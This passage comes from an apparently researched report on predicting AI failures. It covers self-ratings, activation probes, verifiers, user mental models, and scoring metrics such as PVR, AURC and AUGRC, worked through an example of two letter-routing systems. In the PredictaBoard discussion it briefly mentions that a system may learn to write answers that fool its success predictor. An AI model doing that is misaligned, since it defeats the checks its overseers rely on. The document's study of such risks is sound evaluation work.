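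Effort and ability mostly predicted failure better than confidence did. Replacing confidence with the best single rating for each model raised AUROC on the standard tasks by an average of 0.10 for proprietary models and 0.08 for open ones. On harder tasks the gains were 0.07 and 0.09. These figures slightly overstate the method's advantage, because confidence was one of the seven ratings, so the best of the seven could never do worse. Effort also had the lowest calibration error, while confidence was usually too optimistic. Effort did best on tasks that required reasoning, and confidence or ability more often did best when the model only had to recall a fact.

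Combining the ratings helped only when a trained model combined them. A plain average of all seven had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.12 lower than confidence alone. A set of decision trees trained on past results (gradient boosting) improved on confidence alone by 0.05 to 0.11 on standard tasks and by 0.11 to 0.17 on hard ones. So a buyer who has no access to a system's internals may still be able to predict its successes and failures well by collecting several ratings and training a small assessor on them.

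Those ratings came after the answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also told models to reflect before answering hard questions and let them decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 28.2% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it answered after reflecting on confidence, and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to 53.0% after reflecting on effort, although its advance ratings were informative. In such a case the owner could apply a cut-off to the ratings instead of letting the model decide when to decline.

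#### Probes on internal activations

A language model processes a prompt by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in layer after layer. A linear probe is a small predictor that multiplies each number in one of these lists by a learned weight and adds up the results. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, where success meant that the most common of five answers was correct, the probes' average AUROC over three sets of problems was 0.80. A predictor that used the words of the problem reached 0.72, and one that used only its length reached 0.66. But for a small general-purpose model that gave one answer per problem, the problem's length predicted success better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

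They also found that human difficulty is easier to predict from the activations than the model's own chance of success. On 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the probes' estimates of the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true ones, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. A problem that is hard for students isn't necessarily one the model will fail.

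GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, can reason at low, medium or high length before it answers. As the level rose from low to high, its reported accuracy increased from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's reported AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The accuracy figures come from one set of 5,000 competition problems and the AUROC figures are averages over three sets, so together they don't establish a direct trade of predictability for accuracy.

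| Test set | Problems | AUROC, low reasoning | AUROC, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.64 |

On the 5,000 problems where accuracy rose, the AUROC did not fall. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from the 30 AIME problems, of which the model failed only 2 at the high level. A small neural network seemed to recover much of the loss, with an average of 0.76, because it beat the linear probe on those 30 problems (0.858 against 0.375). It did worse on the other two sets. A separate test on 2,975 school competition problems gives better evidence of a decline, with AUROC falling from 0.793 to 0.691 as accuracy rose from about 60% to 84%. Longer reasoning seems to make success harder to predict on some material,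 but by less than the headline numbers suggest.

Probes require access to the model's activations, so in practice the buyer must be able to download and run the model, or the vendor must be willing to compute the probe's output. The model must process each prompt once but doesn't have to write an answer.

#### Checkers that see the answer

A reactive checker has more evidence than any anticipative predictor. Besides content filters, the group includes verifiers, models that judge whether a proposed solution is right. Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Lugoloobi and colleagues used this as a comparison, with the score

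$$c = 1-\frac{H}{\log K}$$

where *K* is the number of answers and *H* their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. Five identical answers give a score of 1 and five different answers a score of 0. If four agree and one differs, the score is about 0.69.

Agreement is expensive to measure. Lugoloobi and colleagues used each kind of predictor to send every problem in a 5,000-problem set to one of five candidates, counting the three reasoning levels of GPT-OSS-20B as separate candidates. With probes, they got 92.1% of the problems right for about $13. With agreement, they got 92.4% right for about $78, because all five candidates had to answer every problem five times before they could compare the scores. Sending every problem to the strongest candidate got 92.0% right for about $40.

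*PredictaBoard* bars predictors from using the system's answers, though they may use its activations. Pacchiardi and colleagues give three reasons: a predictor that reads answers may in effect be solving the task itself, the system may learn to write answers that fool the predictor, and the owner pays for answers that were predictably wrong. These are good reasons for a benchmark, but they don't all apply to a buyer. A misrouted letter does no harm until someone sends it on, so the office could check each routing before then.

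| Predictor | Access it needs | Cost per instance | When it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on text embeddings | Past results only | One embedding and a tiny classifier | Before the system runs |
| Self-ratings | Ordinary use of the system | A short extra exchange, plus the answer if the rating follows it | Before or after the answer |
| Probe on activations | The model's internal numbers | Processing the prompt once | Before the answer |
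| Reactive checker | The system's answers | One or more full answers, plus the check | After the answer |

### Giving every candidate the same budget

Predictability is relative to the predictor's resources, so one candidate can look more predictable than another only because its predictor had more of them. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues reported that their predictor had an AUROC of 0.917 for the largest GPT-3 and 0.857 for the largest Google model. They noted that GPT-3 might be more predictable, or that the predictor might have had more data on it. They had 146,000 records for 4 versions of GPT-3 and 86,000 for 22 Google models, or roughly 36,500 per model against 3,900. The prompts also differed, with up to ten worked examples for GPT-3 and at most three for the Google models, so these results can't establish which family was more predictable.

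A less visible imbalance is in the number of runs used to estimate each candidate's success rates. Lugoloobi and colleagues' predictions correlated more strongly with success rates for two small mathematics models (0.64) than for GPT-OSS-20B (0.40 to 0.58). But they had estimated the small models' success rates from 50 runs per problem and GPT-OSS-20B's from 5. Fewer runs make the labels noisier, which lowers the correlation even if the underlying success rates are equally easy to predict.

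A fair rule is to fix the data and tuning effort before training any predictor. Every candidate gets the same instances, the same split and the same number of runs per instance. Its predictor gets the same features, the same choice of model types, the same number of settings to try and the same data for calibration. If one candidate has more records, the buyer discards the surplus at random. *PredictaBoard* follows most of this rule in its baselines, which apply the same 12 combinations of text representation and classifier to 41 language models, with a fixed split of the test questions. A shared assessor needs extra care because it may predict better for a candidate that resembles the models it was trained on.

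Differences in access are harder to equalize. Suppose Alder's vendor lets the office read activations and Birch's doesn't. With text embeddings alone, the AUROC is 0.60 for Alder and 0.72 for Birch, but a probe raises Alder's to 0.80. If the office compared only the best predictor for each system, it would conclude that Alder fails more predictably, when Alder scores higher only because its vendor allows more access. But the office would use the probe every day, so ignoring it would also be a mistake. The office should therefore make two comparisons. The first uses only the information available for both systems and shows which is more predictable on equal terms. The second uses the best predictor the office can build for each system within the same limit on money and staff time, and should guide the purchase.

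The office can also check whether it had enough training letters by training each predictor on a quarter, a half and all of them. If Alder's AUROC stays at 0.60, more letters probably won't help without better features. If it is still rising when all the letters are used, the comparison is premature.

Among 1,800 training letters, Alder would misroute about 180 and Birch about 270, so Alder's predictor would have fewer failures to learn from. The office would need to test Alder on about 2,700 letters to collect 270 failures. Because the office pays for testing by the letter, it makes sense to use the same number of letters for both systems and accept that learning to predict a more accurate system's failures costs more.

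## When the user has to foresee the failures

Many organisations that buy an AI system never train a success predictor for it. Their staff decide case by case whether to rely on the system. The user is then the success predictor, which Zhou and colleagues allow for by including people as a possible family of predictors in their definition of unpredictability. But a person can't process much data for each decision. A clerk who works with Birch can't compare each new letter with 1,800 old ones, so she relies on whatever pattern she has noticed.

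Psychologists would call that pattern part of her mental model of Birch. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes mental models as simplified representations of the world that people use to process new information and make predictions.

### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI system's pattern of errors. Participants played an assembly-line game in which an AI system called Marvin advised them whether each object was defective. They could accept the advice or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The defects followed a randomly generated rule, so players couldn't judge the objects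 themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

In one game, Marvin failed on every small circle. A player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After she had learned to override the blue ones, she made a mistake on another red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

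Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game and varied Marvin's errors. Teams scored higher when one condition described the errors (such as "red and square") than when players had to learn two ("red and square, or small and circular"). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, because players had more possible patterns to consider.

They also made the errors partly random. In three versions, Marvin was always right on objects outside the pattern and wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of those inside it. In a fourth, it was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside. In all four versions, a player who knew these odds would override Marvin inside the pattern and accept its advice outside it. Accepting that advice earned 4 cents every time in the first three versions, but only 1 cent on average in the fourth (0.85 × 4 − 0.15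 × 16).

In the versions with no errors outside the pattern, the share of players who chose the best action rose to 100% with practice, though players found Marvin harder to trust when its failures inside the pattern were less regular. In the fourth version, the share stayed close to 50% because a moderate number of stray errors kept people from learning the pattern, even though it was still there. Birch's stray errors are much rarer, at 1% of one-product letters, so a clerk has a better chance of noticing its weakness.

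The game made learning easier than it is in most jobs. Players found out at once whether they had decided correctly, and the fallback was always correct. To remove careless participants, Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, which may have excluded some people who tried but couldn't find the pattern.

Bansal and colleagues found that systems with the same accuracy can produce different team scores, which supports Zhou and colleagues' weak claim. Bansal and colleagues also advise developers that a negligible loss of accuracy can often bring a larger gain for the team, but their game didn't test a less accurate Marvin against a more accurate one.

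A good mental model of a system helps people decide when to use it, and sometimes lets them change the situation so that it doesn't fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report on work in a US explainable-AI programme, describes a combat game in which researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it failed in specific situations. One version failed if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI. Similarly, a clerk could split a letter about two products into two letters before giving it to Birch.

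*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* describes another cooperative game, in which the players who won more often had better estimates of the AI's abilities. This is only a correlation, and those players may have been quicker to learn everything. A buyer can also spare users some of the learning by telling them how the system performs on particular groups of cases, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes. For Birch, this would take one sentence about letters on several products.

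### Updates that break what users have learned

A user's mental model can become wrong as soon as the vendor changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of a second study by Bansal's group, reports that an update can raise a system's accuracy and still lower the team's performance. This happens when the new version makes errors on inputs where users had learned to trust the old one.

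The study measured compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{inputs both versions get right}}{\text{inputs the old version got right}}$$

Suppose an update raises Birch's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It now misroutes 40 of the 200 letters about several products, down from 142, but 60 of the 800 about one product, up from 8. A clerk who still accepts Birch's routing of every one-product letter and routes the rest herself now lets 60 errors through, even though Birch is more accurate overall. If the old version routed all 60 of those letters correctly, and the update broke nothing else, compatibility is 790 out of 850, or 93%. Because that overall figure can sound reassuring, a buyer should calculate compatibility separately for the inputs that users accept. For the one-product letters, it is 732 out of 792, and the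 error rate has risen from 1% to 7.5%.

Developers can train an update with an extra penalty for errors that the old version didn't make, but this usually makes the update somewhat less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by adapting the penalty to each user. One version of the method improved the trade-off by 72% for one group in the test data and made it 21% worse for another.

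### Testing a less accurate teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tested the trade of accuracy for team performance directly, but with simulated users. The user in their model sees a recommendation with the system's confidence, and either accepts it or solves the task alone. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the task also costs λ in effort and gives the right answer with probability *a*. If the system's confidence *p* is accurate, accepting is worth *p* − β(1 − *p*) and solving is worth *a* − β(1 − *a*) − λ. The user should therefore accept when

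$$p \ge a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

In the main experiments, the user never errs (*a* = 1) and the penalty is 0.5 for effort and 1 for a mistake, so the user accepts the system's recommendation when its confidence is at least 75%. Below that, the user ignores the recommendation, so its accuracy makes no difference. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that developers could give up accuracy on those cases if doing so improved the recommendations users accept.

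They trained one classifier in the standard way and another to maximise the team's expected utility, then compared them on two artificial datasets and four real ones. They also measured realised utility, which counts the actual payoffs from right and wrong decisions. These are the results for linear classifiers on the real data and on the artificial dataset they designed to illustrate the idea.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
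|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German credit | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO credit risk | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

The artificial example shows that a much less accurate system can make a better team. But realised utility fell on all four real datasets, including when Bansal and colleagues used small neural networks.

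The odd-looking figures for FICO and reoffending both match the score of a user with no system, who solves every task alone and gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Bansal and colleagues report that the FICO classifier had learned to be uncertain about everything, so the user solved every case. Its expected utility "improved" because it stopped giving advice that anyone would accept, though the original advice had raised realised utility to 0.575.

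Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to a known problem in machine learning, in which improving the measure used for training doesn't improve the one used for evaluation. Their formula for expected utility may explain part of the gap. If a well-calibrated classifier is 85% confident, accepting its advice earns 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average, more than the user would earn by solving the task. But the formula uses the probability the classifier gave to the true answer, so it counts 0.70 when the advice is right and −0.70 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. Training on this formula discourages some advice that users would benefit from accepting.

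They also searched exhaustively for linear classifiers with the highest realised utility, using only two features per dataset. On new data, this raised the score by 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for reoffending, but lowered it on the two credit datasets. The potential gain in expected utility also depends on the penalty for a mistake. On the hospital data, the gain disappeared when they raised the penalty from 1 to 5.

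So the most direct test of the strong claim gives it little support outside a purpose-built example. Real users might still benefit more from predictable failures than the simulated users did, because the simulated users could see the system's confidence and didn't have to learn its pattern of errors.

### How people forecast language models

Marvin did one job, but people use a language model for many different ones, and they judge its fitness for a new task from its answers on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that leap. They score a model on the questions people would choose to give it:

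$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is how often people give question *x* to model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A model can be better on every question and still have a lower score, because people may choose different questions for it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She gives the first model only the arithmetic, and all 100 answers are correct. The second impresses her, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 correct answers and 100 errors she didn't expect.

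To learn how people generalise, they surveyed people on questions from 79 tasks in two collections of test questions for language models. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses.

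People generalised in fairly consistent ways. A small language model trained on the responses predicted which pairs would change people's beliefs with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was correct. It predicted a change in belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one case, people who saw Llama-2 70B (a 2023 model from Meta) solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong.

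Vafa and colleagues then used the small model to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared this with what the models could do. If *b* is the estimated belief that an answer will be right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha = yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The weight α sets how much it matters to anticipate wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when they believe its chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). Vafa and colleagues scaled the average score so that a perfect score is 1.

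| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and lowest at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence, and so perform worse in high-stakes use.

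The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the scaled score is close to the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379, against Alpaca's 0.392, means people would be slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's errors. It doesn't mean they would end up with more errors, because the scaling removes most of GPT-4's advantage in making fewer. The difference is also small, and is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on estimated beliefs. The survey participants revised each estimate after seeing just one answer, whereas a regular user may see hundreds.

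*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game in which players read 28 questions and estimate the chance that GPT-4, as OpenAI first launched it, answered each correctly. The game scores them by log loss, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the player gave to what happened. Answering 50% every time guarantees a loss of 0.69.

In July 2026, the average loss was worse than 0.69, the loss of someone who never moved the slider, on every question except the capital of France and an integration problem. The mean of the 28 averages was about 1.40, twice that baseline. But log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A player who is always 99.9% sure and is right four times out of five has a mean loss of about 1.38. The results on Carlini's site show overconfidence more clearly than ignorance, and players with the same hunches could have scored much better by hedging.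 The players also chose to take part, and several of the tasks are unusual, such as drawing with text characters, so the results may not reflect how well people forecast the model's everyday work.

Users often see a model's answer before they decide whether to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models tested, while the models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Both results come from questions chosen to cover the full range of model confidence, though, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

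Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

The wording had more effect. Steyvers and colleagues had the models express low, medium or high confidence, then analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, but these didn't become more accurate. When participants had overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A clerk who can route letters herself is better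 placed, because she can work out the right destination when she doubts the model's answer.

These experiments used models that are now at least two years old, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, though reasoning models give more nuanced estimates. A user who follows a model's stated confidence would tend to accept too many answers on hard tasks and reject some on easy ones. It is less clear whether people have become better at predicting current models' failures. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human-factors paper, notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect teams.

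### A test with the people who will use the system

A buyer can test its own users instead of relying on these older results. The office could give one group of clerks 50 old letters with Alder's results and another group the same letters with Birch's. The groups should be separate because a clerk who has learned Birch's weakness may start looking for it in Alder. Each clerk then reads 100 new letters and, without seeing the outcome, writes down the chance that the system will route each one correctly. If clerks will see the system's routing in daily use, they should give a second estimate after seeing it.

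Suppose that 80 of the 100 new letters are about one product and 20 are about several. Birch misroutes 1 of the 80 and 14 of the 20. A clerk who has noticed the pattern gives each one-product letter a 95% chance of being routed correctly and each of the others 10%. Her Brier score is 0.061, compared with 0.128 for a constant guess of 85%. Her 10% is too low, since Birch routes 6 of those 20 letters correctly, but she has clearly learned something useful about when it fails.

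Alder misroutes 10 of the same 100 letters. A clerk thinks it misroutes long letters more often, so he puts the chance of correct routing at 50% for the 10 longest and 99% for the rest. In fact, Alder misroutes long letters no more often than the others. The clerk's Brier score is 0.113, worse than the 0.09 he would have got by writing 90% for every letter.

The office should also count the errors each clerk would let through. If both accept letters at 95% or above, the clerk using Birch accepts 80 with 1 error, and the other accepts 90 with 9. If the office tolerates an error rate of up to 2%, only the clerk using Birch passes.

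Several clerks should take the test for each system, since people differ in what they notice. But adding clerks doesn't increase the number of system failures in the test, so a firm conclusion about Alder would need more than 100 letters. When a vendor updates its system, the office can repeat the test with clerks who learned on the old version before they use the new one on real complaints.

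## Scoring the system and its predictor as one unit

The office now has two systems and a success predictor for each, either a trained model or a clerk. Ranking the systems by accuracy, or the predictors by Brier score or AUROC, would not show how many letters the office can hand over within its error tolerance.

Accuracy doesn't measure how predictable a system's failures are, which is why Alder looked better than Birch. Predictor scores have a worse fault when used alone, because they can be perfect for a useless system. A predictor that always forecasts a crash gets a perfect Brier score on the car that crashes on every trip. AUROC is undefined for that car because there are no successes to rank above its failures.

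Part of the problem is that the Brier score depends on how often the system succeeds. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues include an adjusted score that corrects for this, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1994. It measures how much a forecast improves on a constant guess of the system's success rate, *c*:

$$W=\frac{(c-o)^2-(f-o)^2}{T},\qquad T=\begin{cases}(1-c)^2 & \text{if } f\ge c\\ c^2 & \text{if } f<c\end{cases}$$

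As in the Brier score, *f* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome. The numerator is the squared error of the constant guess minus that of the forecast. Dividing by *T* scales the result so that a perfect forecast gets 1 and the constant guess gets 0. The predictor's score is the average of *W* over all instances, and it is negative if the constant guess would have done better.

Winkler's score is 0 for both Alder and Birch with constant guesses. It rises to about 0.78 for Birch when the predictor uses the product count. A system that always fails also gets 0, since no forecast can improve on the constant guess.

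But Winkler's score still doesn't measure how good the system is. If the vendor of the day-and-night driving system made it fail on every night trip, the score would rise from about 0.72 to 0.96, even though the system would be less accurate. To avoid rewarding that change, a score has to measure how much work the system gets done as well as how predictable its failures are.

### Ten instances and two pairs

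Suppose two new pairs, A and B, each face ten test instances. Each predictor ranks the instances from most to least likely for its system to get right, so the two pairs may have different instances in first place. In the table, 1 is a success and 0 is a failure. The accepted accuracy in each row is the accuracy on all the instances from the first row through that one.

| Instances accepted | A's result | A's accepted accuracy | B's result | B's accepted accuracy |
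|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

System A is more accurate, at 70% against 50%, but System B has the better predictor, with an AUROC of 1 against 0.57. So a buyer can't choose between them by comparing the two scores side by side.

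The accuracy-rejection curve puts the two together. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed it for medical classifiers that work on gene-activity data. They objected that existing comparisons made every classifier judge every sample, however unsure it was. With *N* instances in ranked order, and *y* equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the accuracy on the first *k* is

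$$\mathrm{Acc}(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_{(i)}$$

The curve plots this against the share rejected, 1 − *k*/*N*. At the left end, the system handles every case, so the curve starts at the system's ordinary accuracy. If the predictor is any good, the curve rises as the share rejected increases.

The predictably valid region, or PVR, is the largest coverage at which the pair stays within an error tolerance ε:

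$$\mathrm{PVR}(\varepsilon)=\max\left\{\frac{k}{N}\;:\;\mathrm{Acc}(k)\ge 1-\varepsilon\right\}$$

Coverage at a given error tolerance is 0 if no accepted set is accurate enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues label coverage by the minimum accuracy rather than the tolerance, so their "0.8 PVR" is the coverage at a tolerance of 20%.

| Error tolerance | A's coverage | B's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
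| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

B wins at 10% and 20%, and A wins at 30%. The lead changes at 25%, where A can accept eight instances with two errors while B can still accept only six. A buyer who doesn't know their tolerance can't tell which pair is better. The ranking of pairs also changes with the threshold for real language models, according to PredictaBoard's project page.

The area score avoids the choice of a tolerance by averaging accepted accuracy over every possible coverage:

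$$\text{Area}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathrm{Acc}(k)$$

It is about 0.77 for A and 0.82 for B. A system that always fails gets 0, the worst possible score.

The curve, the PVR and the area depend only on how the predictor ranks the instances, so, like AUROC, they don't measure calibration. But the office has to decide on each letter as it arrives, so it needs a cut-off. A PVR calculated from test results uses the cut-off that turned out best on those results.

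### How a small test set can flatter a pair

A's accepted accuracy falls to 67% at the third instance, then climbs back to exactly 80% at the fifth. The dip doesn't affect the PVR at 20% tolerance, which gives A a coverage of 0.5. If A had failed on the fifth instance, its coverage would have been 0.2, so that one result accounts for more than half of the region.

If a predictor ranked instances by their true chances of success, expected accuracy could never rise as coverage increased, because each new instance would be no more likely to succeed than earlier ones. So when accuracy recovers, either the predictor has misranked some instances or the system got lucky. The definition uses the largest coverage at which the curve meets the limit, so it tends to favor lucky runs. With ten instances, one success can move accepted accuracy by several percentage points. With thousands, the effect is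 usually small, except at very low coverage.

One possible fix is to end the region where accepted accuracy first drops below the limit. A's coverage would then be 0.2 at both 20% and 30% tolerance, and B would win at all three tolerances. But this rule has the opposite fault, because a pair that failed on its first instance and succeeded on the next 999 would get a coverage of 0.

It is better to choose the cut-off on one set of instances and measure the error rate on another. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, does this. An algorithm takes a target error rate and a required confidence level and returns a cut-off. The researchers then measure coverage and check on held-out data that the error rate stays within the target.

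The second set has to be fairly large if the tolerance is strict. Even if no accepted instance fails, it takes 29 accepted instances to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, and 149 to be equally confident that it is below 2%. The office has 600 test letters, and about 480 of them should concern only one product. If Birch misroutes 5 of those, the observed error rate is 1%, well within the 2% tolerance. But the office can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2.2%, so it would need somewhat more letters to be confident that Birch passes.

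### Criticism of the area score

The area score clearly favors B in the example, but only because of how it weights the errors. Most researchers plot errors instead of accuracy and report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. With the average above, AURC is 1 minus the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, so A gets 0.23 and B gets 0.18.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out how much each error adds to the AURC. In terms of its rank *k*, counted from the instance most likely to succeed, an error adds

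$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

An error at rank *k* lowers accepted accuracy in every row from *k* onwards, and lowers it most in the earliest of those rows, which contain the fewest instances. With ten instances, an error in first place adds 0.293 and one in last place adds 0.010. Moving an error from second to first place adds 0.1, nine times as much as moving one from tenth to ninth.

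Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this weighting and extend the objection to the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. One of their five requirements for a good summary score is that it should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. They show that the AURC fails this requirement.

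| Pair | Results in ranked order | Accuracy | AUROC | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0,1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1,0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| D | 1,1,1,0,0,0,1,1,1,1 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.165 |

C is more accurate than D and ranks its instances better, but D has the larger area because C's first instance failed.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One method had both the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but the other had the better AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and four that it had ranked among its safest answers produced the main peaks in its error curve. The four photographs were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes can therefore determine which method has the better AURC.

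Their alternative is the last column of the table, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It divides the number of accepted errors by all *N* instances, where the AURC divides by the number accepted, so an early error no longer weighs so heavily. Moving an error up by one place adds 0.01 anywhere in a ranking of ten. For a system with accuracy *a*, the formula is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

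This score is half the probability that two instances drawn at random are either both failures, or one failure and one success with the predictor ranking the failure higher. Lower is better, and a system that always fails gets the worst possible score, 0.5. In the first example, A gets 0.135 and B gets 0.125, so B is still slightly better.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six sets of images. Switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six.

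#### Replies to the criticism

Researchers have kept using the AURC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues mention the criticism but treat the score as a legitimate way to redistribute the errors, since the weights average 1 over all ranks. They also prove that estimates from a sample converge on the true value as the sample grows, although small samples give biased estimates. Researchers can therefore measure the score reliably with enough data, but the proof doesn't show that the weights are the right ones.

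A better defence of weighting confident failures heavily is that it suits a buyer who plans to accept only the safest cases. At a tolerance of 10%, this buyer can accept nothing from C, because its accuracy on accepted instances never reaches 90%, but can accept the first three instances from D. D is therefore the better pair for this buyer, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve ranks the two correctly. At a tolerance of 20%, a buyer can accept all ten instances from C and still only three from D, so C is the better pair and the AUGRC ranks them correctly.

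A second defence of the AURC is that it summarises performance over all thresholds, while any single cut-off can mislead because it ignores how the pair does at the others. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) makes this case. The defence works for a benchmark whose users have many different tolerances. It is weaker for a buyer with one use in mind, since an average over all coverages includes many the buyer would never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that is best when it accepts 50% to 70% of cases but worse at 80%. Its area looks good, but someone who needs 80% coverage should choose another method.

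Traub and colleagues would probably agree. They recommend the AUGRC for developing and benchmarking methods, and consider the error rate at a fixed cut-off suitable for a particular application. They suggest calculating the area over only part of the curve when some coverages are clearly irrelevant.

#### Small conventions that change the result

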